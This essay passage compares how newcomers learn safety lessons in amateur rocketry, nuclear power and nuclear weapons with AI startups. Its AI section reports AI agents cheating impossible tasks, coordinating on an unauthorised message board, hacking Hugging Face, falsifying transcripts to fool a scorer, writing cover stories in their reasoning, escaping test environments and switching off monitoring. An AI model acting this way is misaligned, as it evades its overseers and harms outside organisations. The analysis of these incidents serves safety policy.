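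Some people wanted more than the small motors could offer. Large numbers of hobbyists began flying much bigger rockets in the late 1980s, according to Popular Science's *The Biggest Bang*, which describes a 21-foot amateur rocket that climbed about 70 miles. The association eventually wrote a separate code for "high-power" rockets. People who fly them must be adults, need certification to buy the larger motors and need permission from the aviation authorities to launch. This kept many of the ambitious flyers under supervision but made the hobby somewhat less safe. High-power rockets had recently caused several injuries, according to the 2017 briefing. A 40-pound rocket coming down under an open parachute can hit with as much energy as a bullet from a powerful handgun.

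People who made their own motors were harder to accommodate. In an online discussion in December 1999, recorded by Simon and Buck (1999), the association's president asked how it could "clearly separate the activities". Separation protects the hobby's reputation and insurance, but it also cuts off the people most likely to need advice.

Bernard Moon, an 18-year-old from Thousand Oaks, California, died in 2016 when a home-made rocket attached to a skateboard exploded in a school courtyard. He was an honours student who had won places at the county science fair two years running, according to the Associated Press' *Homemade skateboard rocket explodes, kills student*. No school had approved the experiment. HuffPost reports that the rocket did not go off as expected and exploded when he went to check it. Teenagers in Texas and New England had suffered the same kind of accident almost sixty years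 earlier, and the Reaction Research Society already had a rule against approaching a misfire. Early reports did not describe the motor, but the death falls outside the official record whatever the motor was, because the code requires rockets to fly upwards and this one was attached to a skateboard.

### Scaled Composites, 2007

Companies can be new to rocket motors too. Scaled Composites, an aircraft builder in Mojave, California, had made SpaceShipOne, the first privately funded craft to carry a person into space. By 2007 it was developing a much larger motor for SpaceShipOne's successor. The motor used nitrous oxide (laughing gas) to supply oxygen for burning a solid fuel. On 26 July the company ran a "cold-flow" test, in which nitrous oxide flows through the system but nobody lights the motor. Three seconds into the test, an explosion killed three people and seriously injured three more.

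Burt Rutan, the founder of Scaled Composites, said staff had thought the test safe and that it was the company's first test-related injury in 25 years, according to AVweb's *Update on the Scaled Composites Explosion at Mojave*. A year later, the company's *Accident Investigation Update* (2008) described it as "completely surprised". The company had run many tests on similar equipment without incident, and it maintained that existing knowledge about nitrous oxide in rocket motors had not suggested such an explosion was possible.

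Chemists had long known that nitrous oxide gives off heat when it breaks down into nitrogen and oxygen, and that this heat can make more of it break down. In a large tank, this can cause an explosion even without fuel. California's workplace safety regulator cited Scaled for failing to provide "effective information and training" about the hazards of nitrous oxide, according to Live Science's *Report Cites Rocketship Builder in Explosion Inquiry*. The fines came to about $26,000, and the company appealed.

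The citation concerned training, and the regulator issued it while the exact cause of the explosion was still under review, so it does not prove that Scaled had ignored a known lesson. The company's account is not neutral, since prosecutors could still have brought charges when the regulator closed its case. The clearest error was treating earlier successful tests as evidence that the next one was safe. Those tests could have shown that an explosion was unlikely on smaller equipment, but they could not rule one out on the new system.

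Live Science's *Spaceship Builder to Appeal Calif. Fines* reports that the people killed and injured at Scaled had been watching the test from behind a chain-link fence. The six people running the test were unhurt. About 22 miles from the town of Mojave, the teenagers of the Reaction Research Society had been putting their spectators in trenches behind earth banks since the 1950s. The same precaution would probably have saved lives at Scaled, even if nobody there understood how nitrous oxide could explode. But the teenagers took cover for rocket firings, and the Scaled test didn't involve igniting anything.

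## Nuclear safety standards, peer inspection and help to rival states

The rocketry clubs' rules came from members who had seen rockets explode. The nuclear industry's first safety guidance also began with people who knew the danger at first hand, the staff who ran criticality experiments and knew how easily a chain reaction could get out of control. Some of them saw that people in processing plants lacked this experience and needed written advice. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, they "spontaneously set out" to produce it with specialists from the plants, and the *Nuclear Safety Guide* appeared in 1957. Many of the same people later helped write American national standards, which began to appear in the mid-1960s, and then international ones.

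The government probably paid for most of the writing, since it funded the laboratories where the experimenters worked. The plants paid to follow the advice, by buying narrower vessels and hiring criticality specialists. The guide had no legal force unless a regulator wrote its advice into a plant's licence. Even then, a company could break its licence without paying a fine, as happened at Wood River Junction.

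### Did the standards reduce accidents?

Accidents at processing plants fell about tenfold after the mid-1960s. McLaughlin and colleagues say this was "probably" because plants followed the new guidance and senior managers paid attention to the hazard.

The timing of the accidents is poor evidence that the guide itself prevented any. All seven American plant accidents happened after it came out, six of them within the next seven years, probably because the plants were expanding and took years to replace their equipment. But the record for those years would have been much the same whether the guide worked slowly or had no effect.

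The timing fits the national standards better. If American accidents had continued at the 1958–64 rate, there would have been about 30 more by the end of 1999, but there was only one. Luck cannot explain a fall that large. But the United States was also cutting production, and Soviet accidents fell at about the same time. Other countries were also writing similar guidance, including some that never had an accident, so the Soviet record doesn't show what would have happened without standards. Comparing plants that followed the guidance with plants that did not would be more informative, but the review does not do this.

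The causes of the accidents are stronger evidence. All but one of the 22 involved liquids or slurries, mostly in vessels of an unsafe shape, so replacing those vessels must have prevented some accidents. None resulted from a specialist's faulty calculation, which suggests that the plants' figures were sound. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), by the American Nuclear Society's NCSD Education Committee, lists the society's own standards first among the reasons for the improvement. It also lists better design, closer oversight and the sharing of lessons, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

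Standards probably reduced accidents, mainly where they changed the equipment and less where they relied on people to obey a limit. Fear of being caught over a limit could even cause an accident. In December 1968 a sample from an 800-litre tank at Mayak suggested that the tank held about 480 grams of plutonium, above the limit of 400. Organic solvent rich in plutonium was floating on top. The shift supervisor told two operators to draw it off into a glass bottle and empty the bottle into a 60-litre vessel, although the rules strictly prohibited such improvised equipment and vessels of that shape. The second bottleful started a chain reaction, and the operator who was pouring it eventually lost both legs and a hand.

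Everyone evacuated, but the supervisor tricked a radiation officer into leaving him alone and went back in. He apparently tried to move the vessel or pour its contents down a drain, which set off a stronger reaction, and he died about a month later. McLaughlin and colleagues blame at least one death on a supervisor who was overly anxious to get back within the limits before managers found out. They advise regulators to put learning ahead of punishment and encourage people to report such problems.

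Compliance can also lapse unnoticed. By the time of the 1997 accident at Novosibirsk, the plant had been using changed criticality limits for 13 years without the regulator's knowledge.

Owners now have more to lose from an accident than when the standards were new. In the early days, a plant usually restarted after a brief investigation and clean-up. Since the mid-1970s, according to the NCSD Education Committee, an accident has meant a long shutdown and sometimes permanent closure. This gives a company a reason to follow the standards even when no inspector is watching, as long as its managers believe an accident could happen to them.

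### The warning from Davis-Besse

Standards work best for hazards that people already understand. Power reactors kept having unexpected problems, so operators also needed to hear quickly about faults at other plants. In the 1970s, American operators often didn't get this information quickly.

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost the water flow that carried away its heat. The reactor's own cooling water heated up and expanded. A relief valve opened to let off the pressure, then stuck open. According to NRC records, the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes.

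The instruments were misleading. In this type of reactor, high pressure keeps the water from boiling, and a tank called the pressuriser controls the pressure. The operators judged how much water was in the whole system from the level in that tank. With the valve open, water elsewhere began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level there looked high while the reactor was losing water. The operators took this as a recovery and turned off the emergency pumps. Between 20 and 30 minutes later the level collapsed, and they had to restart the pumps.

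Some engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, understood the danger within months. *A Little Background*, a strongly opinionated blog post by Devanney, says that an engineer named Joe Kelly wrote a polite memo on 1 November suggesting that the company warn its customers. Another department, which handled training and procedures, replied sarcastically that the operators had done the right thing.

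Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling, tried again in February. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, Dunn (1978) called the matter "very serious". He explained that Davis-Besse had escaped damage because the reactor had been at extremely low power and its fuel was almost new, so it produced little heat after shutdown. He thought it possible and "perhaps probable" that the water would have dropped below the top of the fuel if the reactor had been at full power with fuel that had been in use for longer.

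Dunn also proposed that operators turn off the high-pressure pumps only if the low-pressure pumps had for about ten minutes been supplying more water than the high-pressure ones could, or if the pressure had returned to normal and the water was no hotter than usual. A high water level in the pressuriser would no longer be enough. Operators could apply this rule without working out where the steam was.

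The rule did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. On 28 March 1979, more than 13 months after Dunn's memo, a relief valve stuck open at the plant's Unit 2, a Babcock & Wilcox reactor that had started up the year before. The control panel showed the position of the valve's switch but not of the valve. The operators had learned to worry about overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency water. This time the reactor was close to full power, and part of the core melted. Nobody was injured, but the unit never ran again. The shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977 later wrote that the event there had started in almost exactly the same way (Derivan, in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*).

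The President's Commission on the accident found that both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had disregarded earlier warnings that operators needed clear instructions. It also counted 11 earlier failures of such valves. In terms of the five steps, engineers recorded the lesson but failed to get their own company to release it. The NRC knew that the valve had stuck, but a report of a stuck valve is much less useful than a rule about when to turn off the pumps.

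Operators were not looking for such lessons either. According to *Learning From Organizational Experience* (Carroll, Rudolph and Hatakenaka, 2002), nuclear plants began as small demonstrations that their builders expected simply to run. Staff paid little attention to minor problems at other plants unless the problems affected production. Herman Dieckamp, president of the company that owned Three Mile Island, told investigators that an inadequate "experience feedback loop" had made the plant vulnerable.

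Dunn's rule would probably have saved the reactor at Three Mile Island if the operators had received and followed it, because the pressure was far too low for the rule to permit them to reduce the cooling water. They would also have needed to know the reason for the rule, since it contradicted their training to avoid overfilling.

### Inspection by other operators

The American companies that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979, and they fund it themselves. According to Carroll's *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* (2004), it was meant to spread lessons between plants and to forestall further government regulation. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an outstanding safety record.

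INPO's main tool is peer inspection. Teams that include staff from other companies' plants visit a station, watch people work and talk to everyone from operators to senior executives, then rate the plant. An experienced operator can usually tell whether a crew understands its procedures. The visitors also take ideas back to their own plants, so inspection passes on tacit knowledge.

The industry's written reports also rely on contact between people. Almost every report lists a person to call, and Carroll likens a database entry to an advertisement for the person who knows the details. Staff who want to copy a practice usually have to phone or visit the plant that developed it, or borrow one of its employees.

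INPO can't shut a plant down, but ignoring its advice would be expensive and embarrassing for a company. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, written in 2012, reports that insurers use INPO's ratings to set premiums and that financial analysts use them to judge the companies' shares. Every year INPO also gathers the chief executives in a closed session and shows them a ranking of plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive who might otherwise turn down a safety manager's request for money knows his peers will see if his plant ranks at the bottom.

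The other executives care because an accident at his plant could close theirs. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book on INPO and the best known on the subject, takes its title from this idea and treats the institute as a surprising success for self-regulation. The Fukushima accident later led to shutdowns across Japan. A year after it, only two of the country's reactors were running, although most of the idle ones had not been damaged. Nuclear power had previously supplied more than 30 per cent of Japan's electricity.

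This shared interest removes part of the problem that keeps laboratories from reporting infections, which is that the person who reports suffers for it while strangers benefit. A nuclear company that helps a weak plant also protects its own reactors. American electricity companies at the time mostly served separate regions, so they lost few customers by helping one another. A new company would have faced the same pressure from the start, because it could hardly open a plant without insurance.

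It is hard to tell how much safer INPO made American reactors, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and companies spent heavily on equipment and training. As NRC chair, Shirley Jackson attributed the improvement of the 1990s to work by both the regulator and the industry on maintenance, risk and self-assessment. INPO's success may also depend on the NRC, since companies have more reason to police themselves when they expect a regulator to step in if they don't.

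A company can also stay in the system and get little from it. In the 1980s, when the cost of building a third reactor had strained its finances, the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut withdrew from industry activities it considered non-essential. Carroll regards such a withdrawal as one of the earliest signs of trouble, because it cuts staff off from the people who could warn them.

In 2002 INPO missed a serious fault at Davis-Besse itself. Inspectors found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the six-inch-thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. In places, only the inner lining, three-eighths of an inch of stainless steel, was still holding in the high-pressure water. There had been several signs of corrosion. Prosecutors later charged two former employees and a contractor with concealing evidence from the NRC.

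The NRC's own review found that foreign plants had already had trouble with similar parts. Many people at the NRC and in the American industry did not know this, and some who did had wrongly decided that it did not apply to American reactors. More than twenty years of peer inspection had not stopped the industry from distancing through differencing, at least when the accident was abroad. Peer inspection also relies on a plant's staff to show visitors what they know, so it can fail if they deliberately conceal something.

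### The world association and Fukushima

After Chernobyl, reactor operators agreed to set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an international version of INPO that shares reports and best practices between countries. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences judged in 2012 that WANO lacked real authority and mainly shared information. It had no financial incentive comparable to the insurance premiums and share prices that backed up INPO's ratings, so operators risked little by ignoring its advice.

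A near miss in France shows what sharing alone could achieve. On the night of 27 December 1999, a high tide and winds of up to 200 kilometres an hour drove water over the sea walls of the Le Blayais nuclear plant, near Bordeaux. The walls were 4.75 to 5.2 metres high. A month earlier, the plant had announced a plan to raise them to 5.7 metres the following year, but the owner, EDF, had delayed the work. The flood cut off most of the plant's power supply and disabled one of the two pairs of pumps in an essential cooling system at Unit 1. Backup generators started and kept the reactors cool.

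EDF and its advisers spent seven years reviewing the flood. They raised walls and sealed doors at most of the French plants at risk, for about €110 million. The lessons for other operators were to protect the backup power supply from water and to rehearse their flood response.

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO, the operator, could have learned from the 1999 flood at Le Blayais, a French nuclear plant. The Japanese regulator had also warned TEPCO about its backup power, so simple ignorance does not explain why the generators were unprotected.

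Before the Fukushima accident, TEPCO belonged to WANO, had a relevant near miss to study and had received a warning from its own regulator, but it still left its generators where a wave could reach them. This is only indirect evidence about WANO, because the academy's review does not report whether WANO had pressed TEPCO to improve its flood defences, or whether TEPCO had refused.

American operators also resisted, despite INPO. The NRC had ordered the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska to raise its flood protection from 1,009 to 1,014 feet above sea level, and the plant's owner contested the order for a time. In June 2011 the Missouri River rose to nearly 1,007 feet around the plant. The old defences would have held with only about two feet to spare. Pressure from other operators may not be enough to persuade an operator to do costly work against a rare event unless a regulator can require it.

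### Safety help between nuclear-armed states

Electricity companies in one country have a common interest in avoiding accidents. Nuclear-armed states share that interest, but they are also potential enemies, and they have no common regulator or insurer. One state can pay for safety measures in another, but either can refuse, and neither can easily check what the other has done.

The United States developed the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code. It protects against use by a thief or a rogue officer. It would not by itself prevent some accidents, such as a fire that sets off the weapon's explosives.

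After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials debated whether to share these locks with Pakistan. They had previously helped France and Russia with sensitive aspects of nuclear security, but decided they could not give Pakistan the locks, according to a New York Times report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007).

The United States spent about $100 million on training and equipment to protect Pakistan's arsenal from theft and terrorism, roughly 1 per cent of its total aid to the country over the same period. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* explains that American law and Pakistani sensitivities both limited the programme. The news agency AFP reported that Pakistan still refused to let American experts into its nuclear sites, and that people in Washington disagreed about whether this had made the programme less effective.

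Pakistan's foreign ministry called the newspaper's account "distorted and exaggerated". It said Pakistan was learning from other countries' best practices and that its "red lines" had always been clear (Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007)). The refusal made sense for Pakistan because an American who could check the locks on a warhead would also learn where it was. A Pakistani general might also reasonably suspect that an American lock contained a hidden way to disable the weapon. The United States therefore paid for security measures whose use it could not fully verify.

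The larger objection to such help is that it may encourage states to acquire nuclear weapons. But Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that denying states the materials and technology for a bomb may discourage some of them while making those that go ahead anyway more likely to build unsafe arsenals.

Suppose that each of five new nuclear states has a 2 per cent chance a year of an accidental or unauthorised explosion, and that foreign help would halve it. Together, the five could expect one explosion every ten years without help and one every twenty with it. But if the prospect of help persuaded five more states to build weapons, the expected rate would return to one every ten years, and five more states could use nuclear weapons on purpose.

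Nobody knows the real figures, but safety help seems unlikely to double the number of nuclear states. Governments build bombs because they fear their neighbours or want prestige, and locks and guards are a small part of the cost. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, before the American programme began. The stronger worry is that help signals acceptance. A government has less reason to stop if it expects cooperation to replace sanctions once it has a bomb.

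Help could also change how a state handles its weapons. A state that keeps its warheads in pieces because it fears theft might be willing to store them assembled and ready to fire once it has good locks. That might raise the risk of a hasty launch, even though the risk of theft would fall.

Feaver and Niou argue that the right policy depends partly on how far the new state's weapons program has advanced. They distinguish four stages: before the state has a weapon, before it deploys one, during deployment, and at full deployment. Early help may remove an obstacle to getting the bomb. Once a state has deployed its weapons, withholding help can no longer stop it from becoming a nuclear power, and an accident could kill people in other countries too. The choice also depends on the state's size, its relations with the United States and its tolerance of risk, and on whether American leaders oppose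 all proliferation or would accept some.

In their model of a small enemy such as North Korea, a rival cannot simply announce that it will help if necessary. North Korea wants to be sure that the United States will never attack, while the United States wants fear of an attack to keep North Korea from deploying weapons. A promise of safety help would suggest that an attack was unlikely and so weaken the threat. This is a deduction from assumptions about what each side wants, not evidence that any government has reasoned this way.

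The United States would have revealed less by explaining the principle of a coded lock than by supplying the device, and Pakistan could have built its own without trusting American parts. But Pakistan's engineers would have been building their first, and the Americans who knew how such locks fail could not have inspected it.

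## AI startups and the safety practice of larger AI companies

An AI startup can read far more about its larger rivals' safety work than Chernobyl's operators could read about the accident near Leningrad. Many large developers publish a safety framework, which explains which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Some tests check whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon or could do AI research unaided. Companies also usually publish a system card for each new model, with test results and known faults. Some companies publish accounts of incidents or let outside specialists examine their work.

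Larger AI companies sometimes publish unflattering test results. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model tried to escape from a secure test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). Anthropic stressed that the model could not have finished the task in these tests without escaping.

However, the large developers have not solved the problem either. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described employees who no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous, but the companies did not deny the difficulty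 in their quoted replies. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead.

One problem is that familiar methods work less well on stronger models. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at earning the reward by cheating. Developers also watch for bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, but the newest models write down less of it and, according to Mills's sources, sometimes write a cover story. Larger companies can therefore teach a startup how to look for dangerous behaviour, but not how to prevent it dependably. AI developers have no precaution as simple to pass on as nuclear engineers' advice to a new plant on how narrow to make its tanks.

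### Newer and older companies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more made the same promise later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists 12 companies that had published one by December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 had not. METR checked the 12 frameworks for nine elements, such as the conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

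Six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Abu Dhabi-based G42. Magic, a coding-model startup, had seven. Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, had five, and the Canadian developer Cohere had four. A small company can evidently write a fairly complete framework, but carrying it out is harder. Magic had a policy before it had detailed tests for dangerous capabilities, which it promised to develop before deploying its most advanced coding models.

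The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that warns of the dangers of AI, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed. Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no published safety framework.

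The three companies that received failing grades are also the three youngest, all founded in 2023. If grades were unrelated to age, the chance of this would be one in 84. But the next youngest, Anthropic, founded in 2021, ranked first. Its founders had worked at OpenAI, so it resembles the new rocket companies that avoided much of the newcomer's disadvantage by starting with experienced builders. Nine companies are also too few to separate the effect of age from that of other differences between them.

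Size and money explain less of the difference between companies. Alibaba Cloud belongs to one of China's largest companies and has no framework, while Magic has one. Companies' own choices seem to matter a lot, because their positions in the index can change quickly. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. They also said that Mistral's leaders consistently downplayed the most serious risks and at times dismissed them, which is a failure to see the lesson as relevant rather than a lack of skill.

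A good grade does not guarantee safety. OpenAI received the index's highest grade for risk assessment, only a C+ according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, but its agents broke into another company about five weeks after the reviewers stopped collecting evidence. The grades are expert opinion and cover only companies that train large models. Most AI startups build products on other companies' models. They inherit the model's safeguards but decide what an agent may do with a customer's files or money, and no index covers those decisions.

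Startups that copy the larger companies' safety policies are also copying policies that keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023. The February 2026 version weakened an earlier commitment to pause, so a startup that had copied the 2025 text would now have a stricter commitment than Anthropic. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar pledges, some citing the risk that competitors might not pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

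Small developers get less personal help than large ones. METR has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. For developers with less advanced models, it offers a sample framework, which it describes as illustrative only. Startups can use the sample to write their own frameworks, but they cannot get from it the tacit knowledge of how to bring out a model's capabilities.

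### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be completed in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents found a place on OpenAI's systems where they could leave one another messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

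These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Two work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

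The first of the five steps, recording the lesson, went unusually well. The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning and covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board. Nobody at Mayak had a comparable record for vessel 18. But the agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts while practising ways to fool the test's automatic scoring. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to use AI to analyse them. The model they used had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. A startup with an equally full record of an accident might not be able to afford to have it analysed.

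There had also been warnings. OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and on 26 June some gained full control of the internal system on which the July agents later met. The incidents in training were outside the investigators' remit, so their report does not establish who at OpenAI knew about them or when.

OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, about a week after Hugging Face detected it. On 26 August, OpenAI and independent investigators published separate reports. The investigators were free to draw their own conclusions, but OpenAI set the scope of their investigation, which excluded how well its safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would help. OpenAI could also remove any information from their report that was not already public. The investigators said that, apart from the cuts they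 marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One of the marked cuts concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model involved.

Despite these limits, a startup can learn from the report that it should check whether a test is solvable, keep agents away from shared storage and watch those that run for days. These precautions are cheap and do not depend on having the same model. But the startup cannot learn which kind of training to avoid, which is probably the more valuable lesson for a company that trains its own models. METR has called for investigations that go on to trace such behaviour to its causes, and accepts that they could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning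 and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted it to give investigators the access and editorial independence that American crash investigators have. The commenter suggested that the law might have to require this after severe incidents.

### Which companies changed anything

Other large companies soon acknowledged incidents similar to the OpenAI break-in. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists their announcements. On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests, which it found by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked.

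Irregular, a startup that tests the security of AI models, had run the tests for Meta and Google. It said that Meta's incident involved a test-environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A supplier that serves several developers can pass both a fault and its correction to all of them, and a new customer will get the correction even if it has never heard of the incidents.

A startup needs other companies' records because its own tests may be too few to reveal rare incidents. Anthropic's figures, three incidents in 141,000 runs, give a rate of about one in 47,000. At that rate, a startup that ran 1,000 similar tests would have only about a 2 per cent chance of seeing at least one such incident, and could easily conclude from its clean record that its agents stay contained.

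OpenAI made the most changes. It said it was setting up more isolated test environments, restricting internet access further and adding monitoring. In late September, after finding that its agents had also interacted with government websites in unexpected ways, it paused training of its most capable models and then delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour. It is unclear whether any startup changed its practice, since press accounts of the aftermath deal almost entirely with the largest companies.

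The changes have not ended the problem at OpenAI. In early October the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Security researchers had already warned that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents (Sabin, 2026, *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*). Some people at OpenAI nevertheless regarded the break-in as a one-off, because the testing was unusual and involved an unreleased model. That sounds like distancing through differencing within a single company. They may be right that later incidents will be less severe, but neither difference removes the main steps, in which agents got an impossible task, found one another and looked outside for help. Five months is too short to tell whether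 OpenAI or anyone else will keep the new precautions.

### Who has to report an incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

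New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same threshold. Companies have only 72 hours to report to the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines start at $1 million and rise to as much as $3 million for repeated violations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The federal government has said it wants to override such state laws, so either act could be short-lived.

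The European Union's AI Act covers more developers. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets more detailed requirements for the companies that sign it, such as defining measurable levels of risk.

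Both American laws put the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must also report incidents, but it only has to publish a short description of each new model. Neither law requires a startup that trains smaller models, or builds on someone else's, to report incidents, though California encourages developers to report those involving models below the threshold.

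Neither American law clearly covers the break-in at Hugging Face. An incident counts if somebody is hurt and it involves stolen model weights or loss of control, or if harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and no published figure comes near $1 billion. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents tampered with records, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not a person. OpenAI's lawyers could argue either way about whether this counts. The laws cover near misses even less clearly.

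A startup would learn little from the incident reports filed under SB 53. According to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, a company must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it was using the model internally. It does not have to give a cause or a remedy, both of which Canadian laboratories must report after an exposure. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the state will publish anonymous, aggregated summaries each year. A newcomer doesn't need to know which company had the accident, but a count of incidents by type also leaves out the sequence of events, which the newcomer could check against its own systems.

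### Why companies keep quiet

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices. The complaint cites OpenAI's October report about agents that disabled monitoring and a later research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Company lawyers who read the complaint will see that candid publications can be used as evidence against the companies that release them.

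However, the complaint also faults OpenAI for not disclosing incidents. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Penalties of $2,500 per violation would matter little to OpenAI unless the court found a great many violations, but the state also wants the company to surrender any profits from the practices. A large developer therefore takes a legal risk whether it publishes or not. A startup is less likely to be investigated, so staying silent is probably safer for it than publishing.

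The lawsuit may have the useful side effect of giving even a small company's lawyers a reason to ask whether its engineers have read about earlier escapes by AI agents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all described such incidents, so a developer whose agents escape in a similar way in 2027 will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

Competition gives companies a second reason for secrecy. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose what data they trained on. xAI argued that such data are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). An explanation of why a model misbehaved may involve the same kind of information. New York's law lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish,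 though they must keep the full versions for five years.

Many incidents probably remain unpublished. In September, people inside and outside the companies told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not yet public. Some came from tests in which the companies deliberately provoked the models, and most had done no known harm outside the companies. But startups need to know which kinds of misbehaviour are most common, and at present only the companies can tell them.

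### Could AI companies inspect one another?

American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants partly because an accident at one could close them all. AI developers have some of the same interest in one another's safety. The break-in at Hugging Face led to calls for a slowdown and tighter regulation that would affect every large developer. OpenAI's spokesman complained that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem all the major developers had identified.

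The comparison with nuclear power fails in other ways too. AI companies compete for the same customers, unlike electricity companies in different regions, and a rival's engineer watching a team at work would learn how it trains its models as well as how it tests them. Nuclear inspectors also had agreed standards to inspect against. Insurers raised premiums for plants that did badly, but there is no sign that xAI's fall in the safety index harmed the company.

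The nearest equivalent to a club of operators is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes general guidance that anyone can read. In 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but a typical startup is not a member.

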